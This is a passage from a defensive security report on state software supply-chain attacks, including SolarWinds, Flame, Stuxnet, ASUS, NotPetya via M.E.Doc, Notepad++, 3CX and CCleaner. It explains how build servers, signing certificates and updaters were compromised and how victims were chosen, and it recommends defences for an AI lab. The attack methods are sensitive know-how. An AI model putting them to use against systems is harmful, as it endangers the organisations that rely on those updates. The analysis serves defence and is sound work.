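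FireEye's security products had not recognised the malware, and an unusual login led to the discovery instead. The earlier warnings suggest that a customer should report a suspicious update even when the evidence is incomplete. Volexity and Palo Alto Networks each had part of the evidence, and only SolarWinds could have compared their reports.

### Victims and attribution

About 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, who led the government's response, said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or about 0.6% of the organisations that downloaded the update. SolarWinds later estimated from a sample of internet address lookups that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The company had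 a reason to prefer a low number, but the two estimates are close, and Neuberger's may include victims whom the same intruders reached by other routes.

Many of the other 18,000 customers were never in danger from SUNBURST. Some did not install the update they had downloaded, and others ran Orion on servers with no internet access.

The victims included organisations with far more security expertise than most. Besides FireEye, the intruders got into Microsoft, Intel and Cisco. They also reached the Treasury, the Pentagon, the Justice and Energy departments, and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The news site Krebs on Security (2021) reported that investigators also found TEARDROP, one of the second-stage programs, at the Commerce Department and the administrative office of the US courts.

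Neuberger said any files or emails on a compromised network had probably been exposed. MITRE records that the intruders collected the email of executives and IT staff, downloaded source code and read companies' internal wikis. TechTarget reported that they viewed source code at Microsoft but could not change it.

Less is known about classified networks. The main official statements do not describe a breach of one. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* notes that SUNBURST could not have contacted its operators from a network without an internet connection, so it would have been of little use there. But governments seldom discuss intrusions into classified systems, so their silence is only weak evidence that no breach occurred.

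The American and British governments attributed the compromise to Russia's SVR in April 2021, and the attribution is strong. The White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) said US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in it. The European Commission blamed Russia without naming the SVR, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*. In 2022 FireEye's analysts also concluded that the intruders were APT29, a group that the US government identifies with the SVR. Russia denies involvement.

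Much of the evidence remains secret, however, and the malware contained few clues about who wrote it. CrowdStrike did not link SUNSPOT to any known group in January 2021, and Meyers told NPR that its makers had removed every human trace from the code.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleged that most employees had administrator rights at some point and that staff could connect to the VPN from devices the company did not manage. It also quoted an internal assessment from 2019 that rated only 2 of 43 access controls as in place, although another 18 may have been.

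The most famous allegation concerned a server that distributed SolarWinds' updates. In November 2019 an outside researcher warned the company that the server's password, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. SolarWinds' executives maintain that this had nothing to do with the Orion compromise, and they are probably right. Someone with the password might have replaced a download, but could not have signed the replacement as SolarWinds. The intruders' method produced a signed file and did not require the password.

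In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, explain that only the claims about a "Security Statement" on the company's website survived. Their law firm had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds on one of the main issues. The Security Statement made specific promises about passwords and access, so it could amount to fraud if SolarWinds knew the promises were false. The judge considered the vaguer assurances in press releases and podcasts to be "corporate puffery".

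The SEC dropped the remaining claims on 20 November 2025 (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). It cannot bring them again, and under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) neither side pays the other's costs. No court decided whether the allegations were true. The 2024 ruling still suggests that customers should ask suppliers specific questions, such as how many people can log in to the build servers. A supplier takes a greater legal risk by lying about this than by merely claiming to take security seriously.

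### Isolated and short-lived build machines

A company can build each release on a new machine that starts from a clean image (a stored copy of an operating system and its tools) and erase the machine afterwards. SUNSPOT relied on a scheduled task that restarted it whenever the build server started, and erasing the server would have removed both. The intruders would then have had to infect each new machine in the short time before it compiled Orion, or alter the image.

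The attackers had more than a year to study SolarWinds' systems, so they might well have managed to alter the image. A company that uses short-lived machines therefore has to protect the image and the system that creates the machines. It can require two people to approve any change to either, and regularly rebuild the image from scratch.

Isolation means blocking the build machines' internet access and preventing logins from the office network. This would have made SUNSPOT harder to install, because the intruders were using stolen staff credentials. It would have done little once SUNSPOT was running, since nothing in CrowdStrike's analysis suggests it needed an internet connection. An isolated machine must also receive source code and outside components, which an attacker can tamper with.

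Two simpler measures would probably have worked against the version of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike analysed. If the build server had been able to read the source files but not change them, SUNSPOT could not have made the swap. Microsoft's compilers can also record a hash of each source file they read, and comparing those hashes with hashes of the files in the repository would have revealed the altered file. An intruder with full control of the server could eventually get around both measures, but would need more complicated malware.

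### Parallel and reproducible builds

SolarWinds' redesign relies mainly on building its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and comparing the results. To avoid detection under this system, the intruders would have had to install SUNSPOT or something like it in all three environments, because a single clean build would have exposed the infected ones. The company also reduced staff privileges and expanded its use of multi-factor authentication.

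Parallel builds would still miss a backdoor in the source code or in an outside component that all three environments use. They also offer little protection if one administrator can log in to all three, which is why SolarWinds separated the credentials. An intruder could also attack the comparison, or replace the file between the comparison and signing. Customers have to trust that the supplier made the comparison.

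Even without an attack, two builds of the same source code often differ, because the compiler may insert the time, a random identifier or the name of a folder. If two servers build the same program five minutes apart and the file includes the time, the two hashes will be completely different, just as they would be if one copy contained a backdoor. An engineer has to examine the files to find out why, and may stop looking carefully after a few dozen false alarms.

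A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source code and tools always produce the same file. Programmers set the date that the compiler inserts to a constant value, process the files in a fixed order, and record the exact version of every tool and component. Anyone with the source code can then repeat the build and compare hashes. They have to leave the supplier's signature out of the comparison because they can't reproduce it without the supplier's private key.

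Independently rebuilding the software from source is the strongest of the defences against SUNSPOT. Anyone who rebuilt Orion from the repository on a clean computer would have got a different file from the one SolarWinds shipped, however well the intruders had hidden on its build servers. Unlike SolarWinds' three builds, this check also works when the supplier is careless or dishonest about its procedures.

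A rebuild would not have revealed a backdoor in the repository itself, as in the Juniper case. It can also miss a backdoor added by a malicious compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that could insert a backdoor into a login program and pass the trick on to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code of either. People who all use that compiler will get matching files, so at least some of them should use a different compiler or one with a separate history.

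Someone also has to rebuild the software, preferably before customers install the update. Volunteers do this for Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser, and the Debian project has made most of its Linux packages reproducible. An AI lab can rebuild many of the open-source components it uses on its own servers. For a closed-source product such as Orion, the lab would have to persuade the supplier to give an independent auditor the source code and build instructions. Few customers can insist on this individually, but several labs that buy the same product might be able to do so together.

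### What the SLSA levels add

SLSA, the standard for build provenance, grades how well a supplier can prove where its software came from. Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build process behind a file. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels. The last column of the table shows how each would fare against SUNSPOT.

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against | Effect on SUNSPOT |
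|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of how the supplier built the package | Mistakes | None |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Tampering after the build | None |
| 3 | A hardened platform, with isolated builds and records that a build can't forge | Tampering during the build | Harder to install and keep running, but not impossible |

If SolarWinds had worked at Level 2, the provenance for an infected copy of Orion would have correctly listed the repository, the source code version, the build server and the hash of the infected file. Provenance identifies the build that produced a file, but only a rebuild can test whether the file is what the source code should have produced.

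Level 3 protects the record from the build. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a presentation on how the code-hosting company GitLab reached that level, explains that GitLab's central system signs the provenance and the build job never has access to the signing credential, so a malicious component running during a build can't forge the record. One customer's build also can't interfere with another's. These rules would have been a real obstacle to SUNSPOT, which stayed on one server and interfered with build after build.

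SLSA's Level 3 requirements would not have stopped an intruder who controlled the build platform, because the intruder could alter the product and still have the platform sign the build record. SLSA requires platforms to follow good security practice but does not define what makes a platform secure. A customer who receives a Level 3 record should therefore ask who runs the platform and who can administer it.

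SLSA's build levels also don't cover the source code. Version 1.0 dropped the standard's source requirements, and version 1.2 brought them back as a separate track. SLSA announced plans for a Build Level 4 when it released version 1.0, but the build levels still stop at 3.

An AI lab needs these defences for its own build system as well as its suppliers', because it writes much of the software that loads its weights. An intruder who put something like SUNSPOT on the lab's build servers would not need to compromise any supplier. The lab can start by building on short-lived machines, from source files that the build can't change. For the few programs that run beside the weights, it can add a second, reproducible build run by different administrators, and install a program only if the hashes from the two builds match.

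## Verifying software updates and the certificates that sign them

A supplier with a clean build still has to get the software to its customers, usually through an updater, a small program on the customer's computer that finds and installs new versions. States have got malware past updaters in several ways, each exploiting a different weakness in how updates are checked.

### How a computer decides to accept an update

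A careful updater makes four checks.

1. Server. The updater contacts an address that the supplier built into it, and the server presents a certificate to prove that it controls that address. The server replies with a manifest, a short file giving the newest version number and where to download it.

2. Version. The updater compares that number with the installed version and refuses anything older. Otherwise an attacker could offer a genuine old release with well-known flaws.

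3. Signature. The updater calculates the hash of the downloaded file and uses the supplier's public key to check that someone with the matching private key signed it.

4. Certificate chain. A certificate links the public key to the supplier's name. A certificate authority signs the certificate, and a higher authority may vouch for the first. The chain has to end at a root certificate that the computer already trusts. The computer should also check that the certificate permits code signing, that it has not expired, and that its issuer has not revoked it, meaning cancelled it early.

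An attacker who controls the server's replies can defeat the version check by sending a higher version number, unless the supplier also signs the manifest. The table shows how the other checks failed.

| Case | Server | Signature and certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Flame | An infected computer nearby posed as the update server | Forged certificate |
| Stuxnet's drivers | Not involved | Genuine certificates, stolen keys |
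| ASUS | Genuine server carrying the attackers' files | Genuine certificates that the attackers could use |
| M.E.Doc | Genuine server | No forgery needed, because the backdoor was in the official update |
| Notepad++ | Genuine address, but attackers redirected some requests | The updater did not check downloads properly |

### Flame's forged certificate

A certificate authority signs the hash of a certificate, so if two certificates have the same hash (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. The makers of Flame, an espionage toolkit discovered in May 2012, produced a collision in MD5, an old hash function that Microsoft still used for one type of certificate.

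As a toy example, suppose a file's hash is the last two digits of the sum of its numbers. A harmless certificate starts with numbers that add up to 41, and a forged one with numbers that add up to 78. The attacker adds filler worth 59 to the first and 22 to the second, so both reach 100 and hash to 00. If both then have the same ending, worth 15, both hash to 15. Once Microsoft signs the harmless certificate, the attacker can copy the signature to the forged one.

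MD5 is much harder to manipulate, but academics demonstrated this kind of attack in 2008. Trail of Bits' *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012) calls Flame the first case discovered in real use.

The harmless certificate came from the licensing system for Terminal Server, a Microsoft product that lets staff log in to Windows servers remotely. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how outsiders could obtain licensing certificates that led up to Microsoft's root. On versions of Windows before Vista, an attacker could sign code with one of these certificates without forgery. Later versions rejected the certificates because they contained a field marked "critical" that Windows did not recognise, so the attackers needed the collision to remove that field.

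They also had to predict everything Microsoft would put in the harmless certificate, including its dates and serial number. The serial numbers followed a pattern, so the attackers could request a few certificates, work out the likely next number, and prepare the collision for it. In the forged certificate, the troublesome field was inside an obsolete one, where Windows ignored it.

The Dutch research institute CWI found that the attackers behind Flame had used a previously unknown variant of the collision attack, which may have been in development before June 2009. CWI called the work "world-class cryptanalysis", which supports the view that a state built Flame.

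To deliver a false update, an attacker with a forged certificate also had to get between the computer and the update server, according to Microsoft, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Flame did this from a machine it had already infected. Many Windows computers automatically look for a proxy, a machine on the local network that relays their web traffic. The infected machine identified itself as the proxy. When another computer asked for Windows updates, the infected machine sent it a program signed with the forged certificate, and that program installed Flame.

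In June 2012 Microsoft withdrew trust from all the certificate authorities, past and present, used for Terminal Server licensing. Its replacement certificates can't sign code, and they lead to a separate root that customers' computers don't trust. They used SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers published a collision in 2017, but the separate root limits what a forger could gain. An AI lab that issues its own certificates should restrict them in the same way, so that a certificate that lets a laptop join the office Wi-Fi, for example, can't sign software.

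### Stuxnet's stolen keys

Stuxnet's makers signed its Windows drivers with private keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so they did not need to forge the signatures. Nobody has publicly established how they got the keys. *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, from the Russian security company Kaspersky, notes that both firms seemed to have offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which could point to an insider, but also suggests that malware might have stolen the keys.

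VeriSign, which had issued the certificates, revoked both in July 2010. According to Kaspersky, this stopped the attackers from signing new malware, but Windows would still load the existing Stuxnet drivers without any warning. It also kept loading the legitimate drivers that the two companies had signed. Defenders therefore had to block Stuxnet's files directly.

Two related espionage programs, Duqu and Duqu 2.0, used the same method. Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0* reports that the programs used certificates from two more Taiwanese companies, C-Media and Foxconn. Many researchers believe Israel alone created both programs.

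Criminals steal signing keys too. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows still accepted them for drivers, and other attackers soon used them to sign malware, as TechPowerUp reported. An AI lab should not trust a driver just because it has an Nvidia signature.

### ASUS: malicious files on the official server

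The ASUS attackers were looking for about 600 particular machines and used the company's own update servers to distribute a backdoored updater. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) reports that the operation ran from June to November 2018 and that over 57,000 Kaspersky customers installed the updater. Kaspersky discovered the operation in January 2019.

The malicious files had valid ASUS signatures from two certificates. Kaspersky (2019) later found that ASUS had signed at least 3,000 legitimate files with the same certificates, which made the certificates very hard to revoke. The genuine ASUS programs that Kaspersky compared with the malicious files used a different certificate, of a type that requires the key to be kept in special hardware. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had been unable to use that hardware and had either copied the less protected keys or found a computer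 at ASUS where they could sign with them.

Another clue was that the attackers had built their malware into an ASUS program from March 2015. Users on Reddit had also puzzled over a "critical" ASUS update with no name or version number. An updater that accepted only the certificate ASUS normally used for that product would probably have rejected the malicious files.

Kaspersky tentatively linked the operation to a group that Microsoft calls BARIUM, which security researchers generally consider Chinese. The evidence is mainly similar code and tools, so the attribution is weaker than the one for SolarWinds. ASUS (2019) acknowledged an attack on its update servers but said it had affected only "a small number of devices". A month after Kaspersky's warning, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates.

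### M.E.Doc: the update that spread NotPetya

About 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the accounting program M.E.Doc. *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, found a backdoor in the program's updates from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. The attackers used the last one to launch NotPetya on 27 June, so they had been able to tamper with updates for at least ten weeks. ESET thought they had almost certainly obtained the program's source code. If they inserted the backdoor before M.E.Doc's developer finished an update, any signature the developer then added would have been valid.

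The backdoor also communicated through M.E.Doc's update check. Each time the program checked the official server for a new version, the backdoor attached stolen passwords and the registration numbers of the businesses whose accounts were on the machine. It received commands from the same server. A firewall that allowed M.E.Doc to contact only its own supplier would have let all of this traffic through.

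Cisco's investigators found that someone had logged in to M.E.Doc's update server with stolen administrator credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials*. The intruder redirected update traffic to another machine for several hours, then restored the original settings and wiped that machine. M.E.Doc's maker had denied any compromise for several days before giving Cisco access.

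The attribution of NotPetya to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, is strong. Within days, ESET blamed a group it calls TeleBots, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya and puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. No court has tried the officers, so these remain accusations.

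### Notepad++: redirected requests

Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers, so it may well be on an AI lab's laptops without appearing in any purchase record. In February 2026 its maintainer, Don Ho, announced that attackers had broken into the company that hosted the project's website. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces his statement, which dates the compromise from June to 2 December 2025. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when the hosting company updated its core software. But they still had passwords for internal services and could have continued to redirect update requests until 2 December.

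The redirected computers downloaded malware because the updater did not properly verify what it received. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports malicious updates from July to October, aimed at about a dozen machines. The targets included a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam. There may have been other targets, since Kaspersky sees only its own customers' machines.

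Rapid7's *Chrysalis, Notepad++, and Supply Chain Risk* (2026) attributes the operation with moderate confidence to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group. DomainTools' *Lotus Blossom (G0030) and the Notepad++ Supply-Chain Espionage Campaign* reaches the same conclusion with moderate to high confidence, but it draws heavily on other companies' findings, so it is only partly independent. China was probably responsible, though this is less certain than Russia's responsibility for NotPetya.

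There is no evidence that the attackers altered the source code. Notepad++ (2025) fixed the main weakness in December by making the updater check the installer's signature and certificate. Version 8.9.2, released in 2026, also checks a signature on the manifest. An attacker who takes over the server can now delay an update but can't substitute another program without a signing key.

### Protecting keys and updates

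The first defence is to keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. Since June 2023, industry rules have required hardware protection for the keys of all new publicly trusted code-signing certificates. The module prevents a thief from copying the key but not an intruder from using the device to sign something, so a supplier should require two people to approve each release. The approvers also need to know that the build is clean, because SolarWinds itself signed its infected releases.

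The supplier should keep signing keys off the servers that distribute its updates. An open-source design called The Update Framework (TUF) also divides the signing between several keys. One key approves the release files and another signs a short-lived statement of which release is current. If that statement expires after a day, the updater can detect within about a day that an attacker who controls the server is hiding a security update. The most important keys stay offline, and the supplier can require, say, three of five people to sign any change to them.

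A public log of signatures makes secret signing harder. The supplier adds the hash of every release to a log that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed, and the updater refuses any file whose hash is not in it. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This lets an updater quickly confirm one entry among a billion using about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

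Kaspersky found 230 different samples of the ASUS malware. If every update had needed an entry in a public log, the attackers would have had to publish one for each sample, and ASUS could have spotted releases it had not made. But someone has to read the log, and an entry doesn't show that a release is harmless.

A staged rollout installs an update on a few machines first and on the rest later. This limits the damage from faulty or openly destructive updates. It is much weaker against espionage because a small test group, like a small sample of inspected servers, will probably not include the one machine the attackers have chosen.

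A lab can make such selection harder by downloading each update once and distributing that copy to all its machines. But if the attackers poison that copy, every machine gets it, so the lab should compare its hash with the one in the public log or with the hash of a copy downloaded through an unrelated network.

The last defence is to revoke a stolen certificate quickly. A certificate authority publishes a list of revoked certificates, but many computers accept a signature if they can't reach the list. A trusted timestamp, which proves when the supplier signed a file, lets the authority cancel only signatures made after the theft. Even then, legitimate files signed after the theft stop working, so suppliers are reluctant to revoke.

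A supplier can reduce this burden by using a separate certificate for each product and replacing certificates often, so that each covers a few dozen files instead of 3,000. It should also practise replacing them before it has to do so in an emergency like the TanStack incident.

A lab can keep a list of approved software hashes for its own servers and block everything else. Removing a hash from the list blocks that software even if the supplier never revokes the certificate.

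### Install now or wait?

Customers who install every update immediately will install a malicious one just as quickly. Waiting may give them time to hear a warning, but meanwhile attackers can exploit the flaws that the update fixes. Attackers can often find those flaws by comparing the old and new versions, so releasing an update can itself make delay more dangerous.

Installing updates quickly exposed M.E.Doc's customers to a backdoor, but it may also have protected most of them from ransomware. On 18 May 2017, three days after the second backdoored update, the attackers used M.E.Doc to send out ransomware, but it infected few machines. ESET's hypothesis is that a clean update on 17 May, which the attackers had not expected, had removed the backdoor from most customers' computers.

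A company that installed each M.E.Doc update exactly a week after its release would also have had a clean version on both 18 May and 27 June. But it would still have had a backdoor for ten days from 21 April and for two days in late May, and the attackers could have stolen its passwords during either period.

NotPetya spread within networks partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March, 105 days before the attack. Companies would therefore have done best to delay their accounting updates and install their Windows updates immediately, but they could not have known that in advance.

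Delaying an update also helps only if somebody discovers the problem during the delay. The ASUS and Notepad++ attacks went on for months before anyone exposed them, so waiting a week or two would have made little difference.

How long a lab should wait before installing an update depends mostly on how exposed the program is. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the VPN a lab uses and have a 1% chance of getting in each day, while the update that fixes it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being poisoned. Waiting a week gives the attackers about a 6.8% chance of getting in, and avoids at most a 0.01% chance of installing a poisoned update. For a text editor with no known flaw, waiting adds almost no risk. These probabilities are invented, but the ones for the VPN would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred to change the answer. Mandiant's earlier figures also support updating exposed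 systems quickly, since exploits were the most common way in.

A lab could therefore install urgent fixes for internet-facing systems within hours and hold routine updates for several days. The GPU driver on servers that store weights is a harder case because a compromised version could do so much damage. If exploiting a newly disclosed driver flaw requires the ability to run programs on those servers, the lab can restrict that access while it tests the new driver. If outsiders can exploit the flaw through the model's public service, the lab may have to disable the affected feature or take some servers offline until the tests finish.

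## Finding the chosen victims of a mass compromise: 3CX and other cases

Even a lab that times its updates carefully may learn that it has installed a malicious one. It then has to find out whether the attackers stopped at the first implant, as they do with most customers, or chose the lab for further attack. Customers of 3CX faced this question in March 2023, when the telephone-software company revealed that hackers had altered its desktop app for calls, chat and video meetings. More than 600,000 organisations used the company's products.

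### From X_TRADER to 3CX

The attack began at Trading Technologies, a company that did no business with 3CX. It had sold a futures-trading program called X_TRADER, mainly to banks and their clients, and retired it in April 2020. According to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, hackers inside Trading Technologies' network signed an altered X_TRADER installer with the company's certificate in November 2021, and it soon appeared on the company's website. Nobody has explained how they built and signed a discontinued program without anyone noticing.

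In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer. Digital Watch's *3CX software supply chain attack was caused by another supply chain attack* dates the download to April. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* describes what followed, based on the findings of Mandiant, which 3CX had hired to investigate:

1. Malware in the installer gave the attackers administrator-level control of the computer, and they apparently stole the employee's 3CX login from it.
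2. Two days after infecting the computer, they used that login to enter 3CX's network through its VPN.
3. They moved from machine to machine, collecting more credentials. For this they used a free tunnelling tool, which they renamed MsMpEng.exe after part of Microsoft's antivirus software.
4. They reached the build environments for both the Windows and the macOS versions of the app and installed backdoors in each.

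In March 2023, customers began downloading signed 3CX apps that contained the attackers' code. Mandiant said this was the first time it had seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another. Attackers have since done the same with open-source packages, most destructively in 2026.

Mandiant has "high confidence" that the group responsible, which it calls UNC4736, has links to North Korea. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* (2023) attributes the operation to Lazarus, a North Korean group, with medium to high confidence. It relies partly on a backdoor called Gopuram, which Kaspersky had found in 2020 on the same machines as earlier Lazarus malware. CrowdStrike also blamed a part of Lazarus, according to SecureWorld (2023). The attribution is strong, although the companies were studying much of the same malware. The group seems to have wanted money, since the known targets of the later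 malware were mostly cryptocurrency firms.

Trading Technologies objected to the description of its role. In Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, a spokesperson said the company had never supplied 3CX, that X_TRADER required an account, and that no one had reason to download it after early 2020. The company said it had "no idea" why a 3CX employee had done so and had not had time to verify Mandiant's findings.

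Trading Technologies is right that it was not 3CX's supplier, because 3CX did not rely on X_TRADER for anything. But the employee evidently trusted an installer that came from the maker's website with the maker's signature, and that was all the attackers needed. Trading Technologies counted 97 people who had downloaded the program, and Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe* identifies four affected organisations besides 3CX, including two in the energy sector.

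### What an inventory would have missed

No inventory of 3CX's suppliers would have listed X_TRADER. The company hadn't bought it, no work computer needed it, and its maker had stopped supporting it. A lab can't solve this by listing everything its employees install at home, since the list would never be complete and the employees would reasonably object.

The inventory should instead include every device that can log in to the lab's network, whoever owns it. The lab can then refuse connections from computers it doesn't manage. A password stolen from a home computer would be of little use, because the attacker's own machine would also be refused. Requiring a hardware key at login would also help, although malware on the employee's computer can wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session.

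Even if the lab's device list is perfect, managed laptops could still have unexpected software on them. The lab can extend its list of approved software from its servers to these laptops. This matters most for the people who administer its build servers and weight stores. They should also do that work on a separate computer that has no trading programs or similar software.

### How attackers choose their victims

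An attacker who has altered a popular program usually has far more victims than he can use. In most known cases, the operators, or a script they wrote, check the data the first implant sends back and send a second stage to the few machines that match what they are looking for. The other machines receive nothing more, and some implants shut down permanently.

The table compares five operations. The shares are calculated from the two columns before them.

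| Operation | Received the altered software | Selected | Share selected | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner (2017) | 2.27 million computers | 40 computers | 0.0018% | Company networks |
| ASUS (2018, disclosed 2019) | Possibly over 1 million users | About 600 hardware addresses | About 0.06% | Hardware addresses |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | Under 0.6% | Domain names |
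| 3CX (2023) | Hundreds of thousands of customers | Fewer than 10 computers seen by Kaspersky | Under 0.01%, very uncertain | Probably by hand |
| DAEMON Tools (2026) | Several thousand infection attempts seen by Kaspersky | About a dozen computers | Under 1% | By hand |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The SolarWinds figures are numbers of organisations, and the CCleaner figures are numbers of computers. The ASUS figure is the number of addresses that Kaspersky extracted from the malware, not the number of confirmed victims. Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* adds that at least one address belonged to a virtual network adapter, so everyone who used that adapter had the same address.

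The figures in the 3CX row are the weakest. Kaspersky sees only its own customers' machines, so the real number of selected computers was probably higher. The download count is an estimate that SC Magazine relayed in *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps*. 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later told CNN that he didn't know how many customers had downloaded the app, according to KEYT.

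The SolarWinds intruders chose their targets by organisation, using the network names that the SUNBURST implant sent back, and could switch it off at customers who didn't interest them.

CCleaner is a free program that clears unneeded files from Windows computers. Attackers got into the build server of its maker, Piriform, in spring or early summer 2017, shortly before the Czech security company Avast bought Piriform. A version they had altered came out on 15 August. It sent the attackers each computer's name and network domain, along with lists of installed and running programs.

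Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, obtained files from the attackers' server and read the code that selected victims. The server checked each computer against lists of company domains, internet addresses and computer names, and sent the second stage only if it found a match. iTnews' *Avast-spread CCleaner malware targeted tech companies* names Microsoft, Intel, Samsung, Google and Cisco itself among the listed companies.

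The target list changed during the operation. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) suggests that the attackers also looked through the computers that had reported in and picked out interesting companies they hadn't originally planned to attack. They connected to the server 83 times, mostly on weekdays, which suggests that they were doing this as a job.

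The evidence about who the attackers were is mixed. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018) names a Chinese group called Axiom as the likely culprit. The server's clock was set to Chinese time and some of the code overlapped with an espionage group's earlier malware, but an impostor could have faked both. The operators' working hours fitted a time zone further west than China's. China is the leading suspect, but the evidence against it is much weaker than the evidence against Russia in the SolarWinds case.

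The ASUS attackers had chosen their targets before they released anything. They put a list of hardware addresses, the numbers that identify network adapters, inside the malicious updater. If a computer's address wasn't on the list, the updater produced no network activity. Kaspersky says this is why it stayed hidden for so long. The attackers must have collected the addresses somewhere else first, and nobody has publicly established where.

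On 3CX customers' machines, the malware waited one to four weeks before acting, according to MITRE. It then found its control server through icon files on GitHub and downloaded a program that collected system information and browser history. The operators installed Gopuram only on the machines they wanted. 3CX said the files were dormant on most of the affected systems, according to ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*. The delay was probably meant to avoid detection, but it may have protected many customers because security companies exposed the operation so quickly.

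The clearest sign of attackers choosing victims by hand comes from DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images, whose official installers carried malware from 8 April 2026. Kaspersky found that the attackers tried to profile thousands of computers in more than 100 countries, then sent a small backdoor to about a dozen. Some of their commands misspelled file names, such as "chiper" for "cipher", which stopped the backdoor from starting. The mistakes differed between machines, which suggests that people typed the commands instead of running a script. The attackers installed their most advanced tool at only one organisation, an educational institution in Russia. The malware contains Chinese text, but Kaspersky has not attributed the operation to any group.

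### Why a clean scan proves so little

Security teams normally respond to a widespread infection by scanning as many affected machines as possible, working out from that sample what the malware does, and cleaning the rest accordingly. This works for ordinary criminal malware, which does much the same thing on every machine, but it fails when the attackers treat one machine in 57,000 differently, as they did with CCleaner.

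Avast made this mistake when it concluded that the attackers had never activated the second stage of the CCleaner compromise, which had reached 40 computers. Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) noted that about 30% of CCleaner's users also ran Avast's security software. Data from those machines showed no sign of the second stage, so Avast told customers that they did not need to restore their computers from backups.

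If each of the 40 computers had independently had a 30% chance of running Avast's software, the chance that none did would have been 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million. Even if they had belonged to only ten companies, each using one security product throughout, the chance would have been 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. So either some of the computers ran the software and it missed the second stage, or, more probably, the attackers had selected technology companies that were much less likely to use Avast than the average CCleaner user, which made the 30% sample unrepresentative.

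The attackers also knew which programs each computer was running, including its security software. Cisco Talos pointed out that this let them check, before sending a second stage to a computer, that it would go undetected there. A clean result from that security software is therefore especially weak evidence that the computer was not compromised.

Investigators settled the number using the attackers' own database. Cisco Talos first saw about four days of records, which listed 20 computers with the second stage. Avast later found a backup on another server, which raised the total to 40 and left only a 40-hour gap in the records. The final target list would have been misleading on its own, because it omitted the two companies with the most infected machines, one Taiwanese and one Japanese. The attackers had apparently removed them once the second stage arrived.

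A customer can learn very little about whether the attackers chose it from news that they left other customers alone. During the SolarWinds investigation, Symantec found the first implant on over 2,000 computers at more than 100 of its customers and had not seen any further action by the attackers, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. That was good news for those customers, but there would be thousands of untouched customers whether or not the attackers had chosen any other particular one.

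An AI lab is also much more likely to interest a state than the average customer. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that the attackers chose it, and its scan would recognise the second stage 40% of the time. A clean scan lowers the chance only to 37.5%:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375

An ordinary customer starts at 0.6%, and the same clean scan lowers that to about 0.4%. The customer can reasonably stop investigating at that point, but the lab can't. These starting figures are invented, and the 3CX attackers, who wanted cryptocurrency, might well have had no interest in a lab. But the lab won't know the attackers' aims in the first days, and the CCleaner operators seem to have added companies to their targets after seeing them in the data. The lab should therefore investigate as if the attackers had chosen it.

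### How the operations came to light

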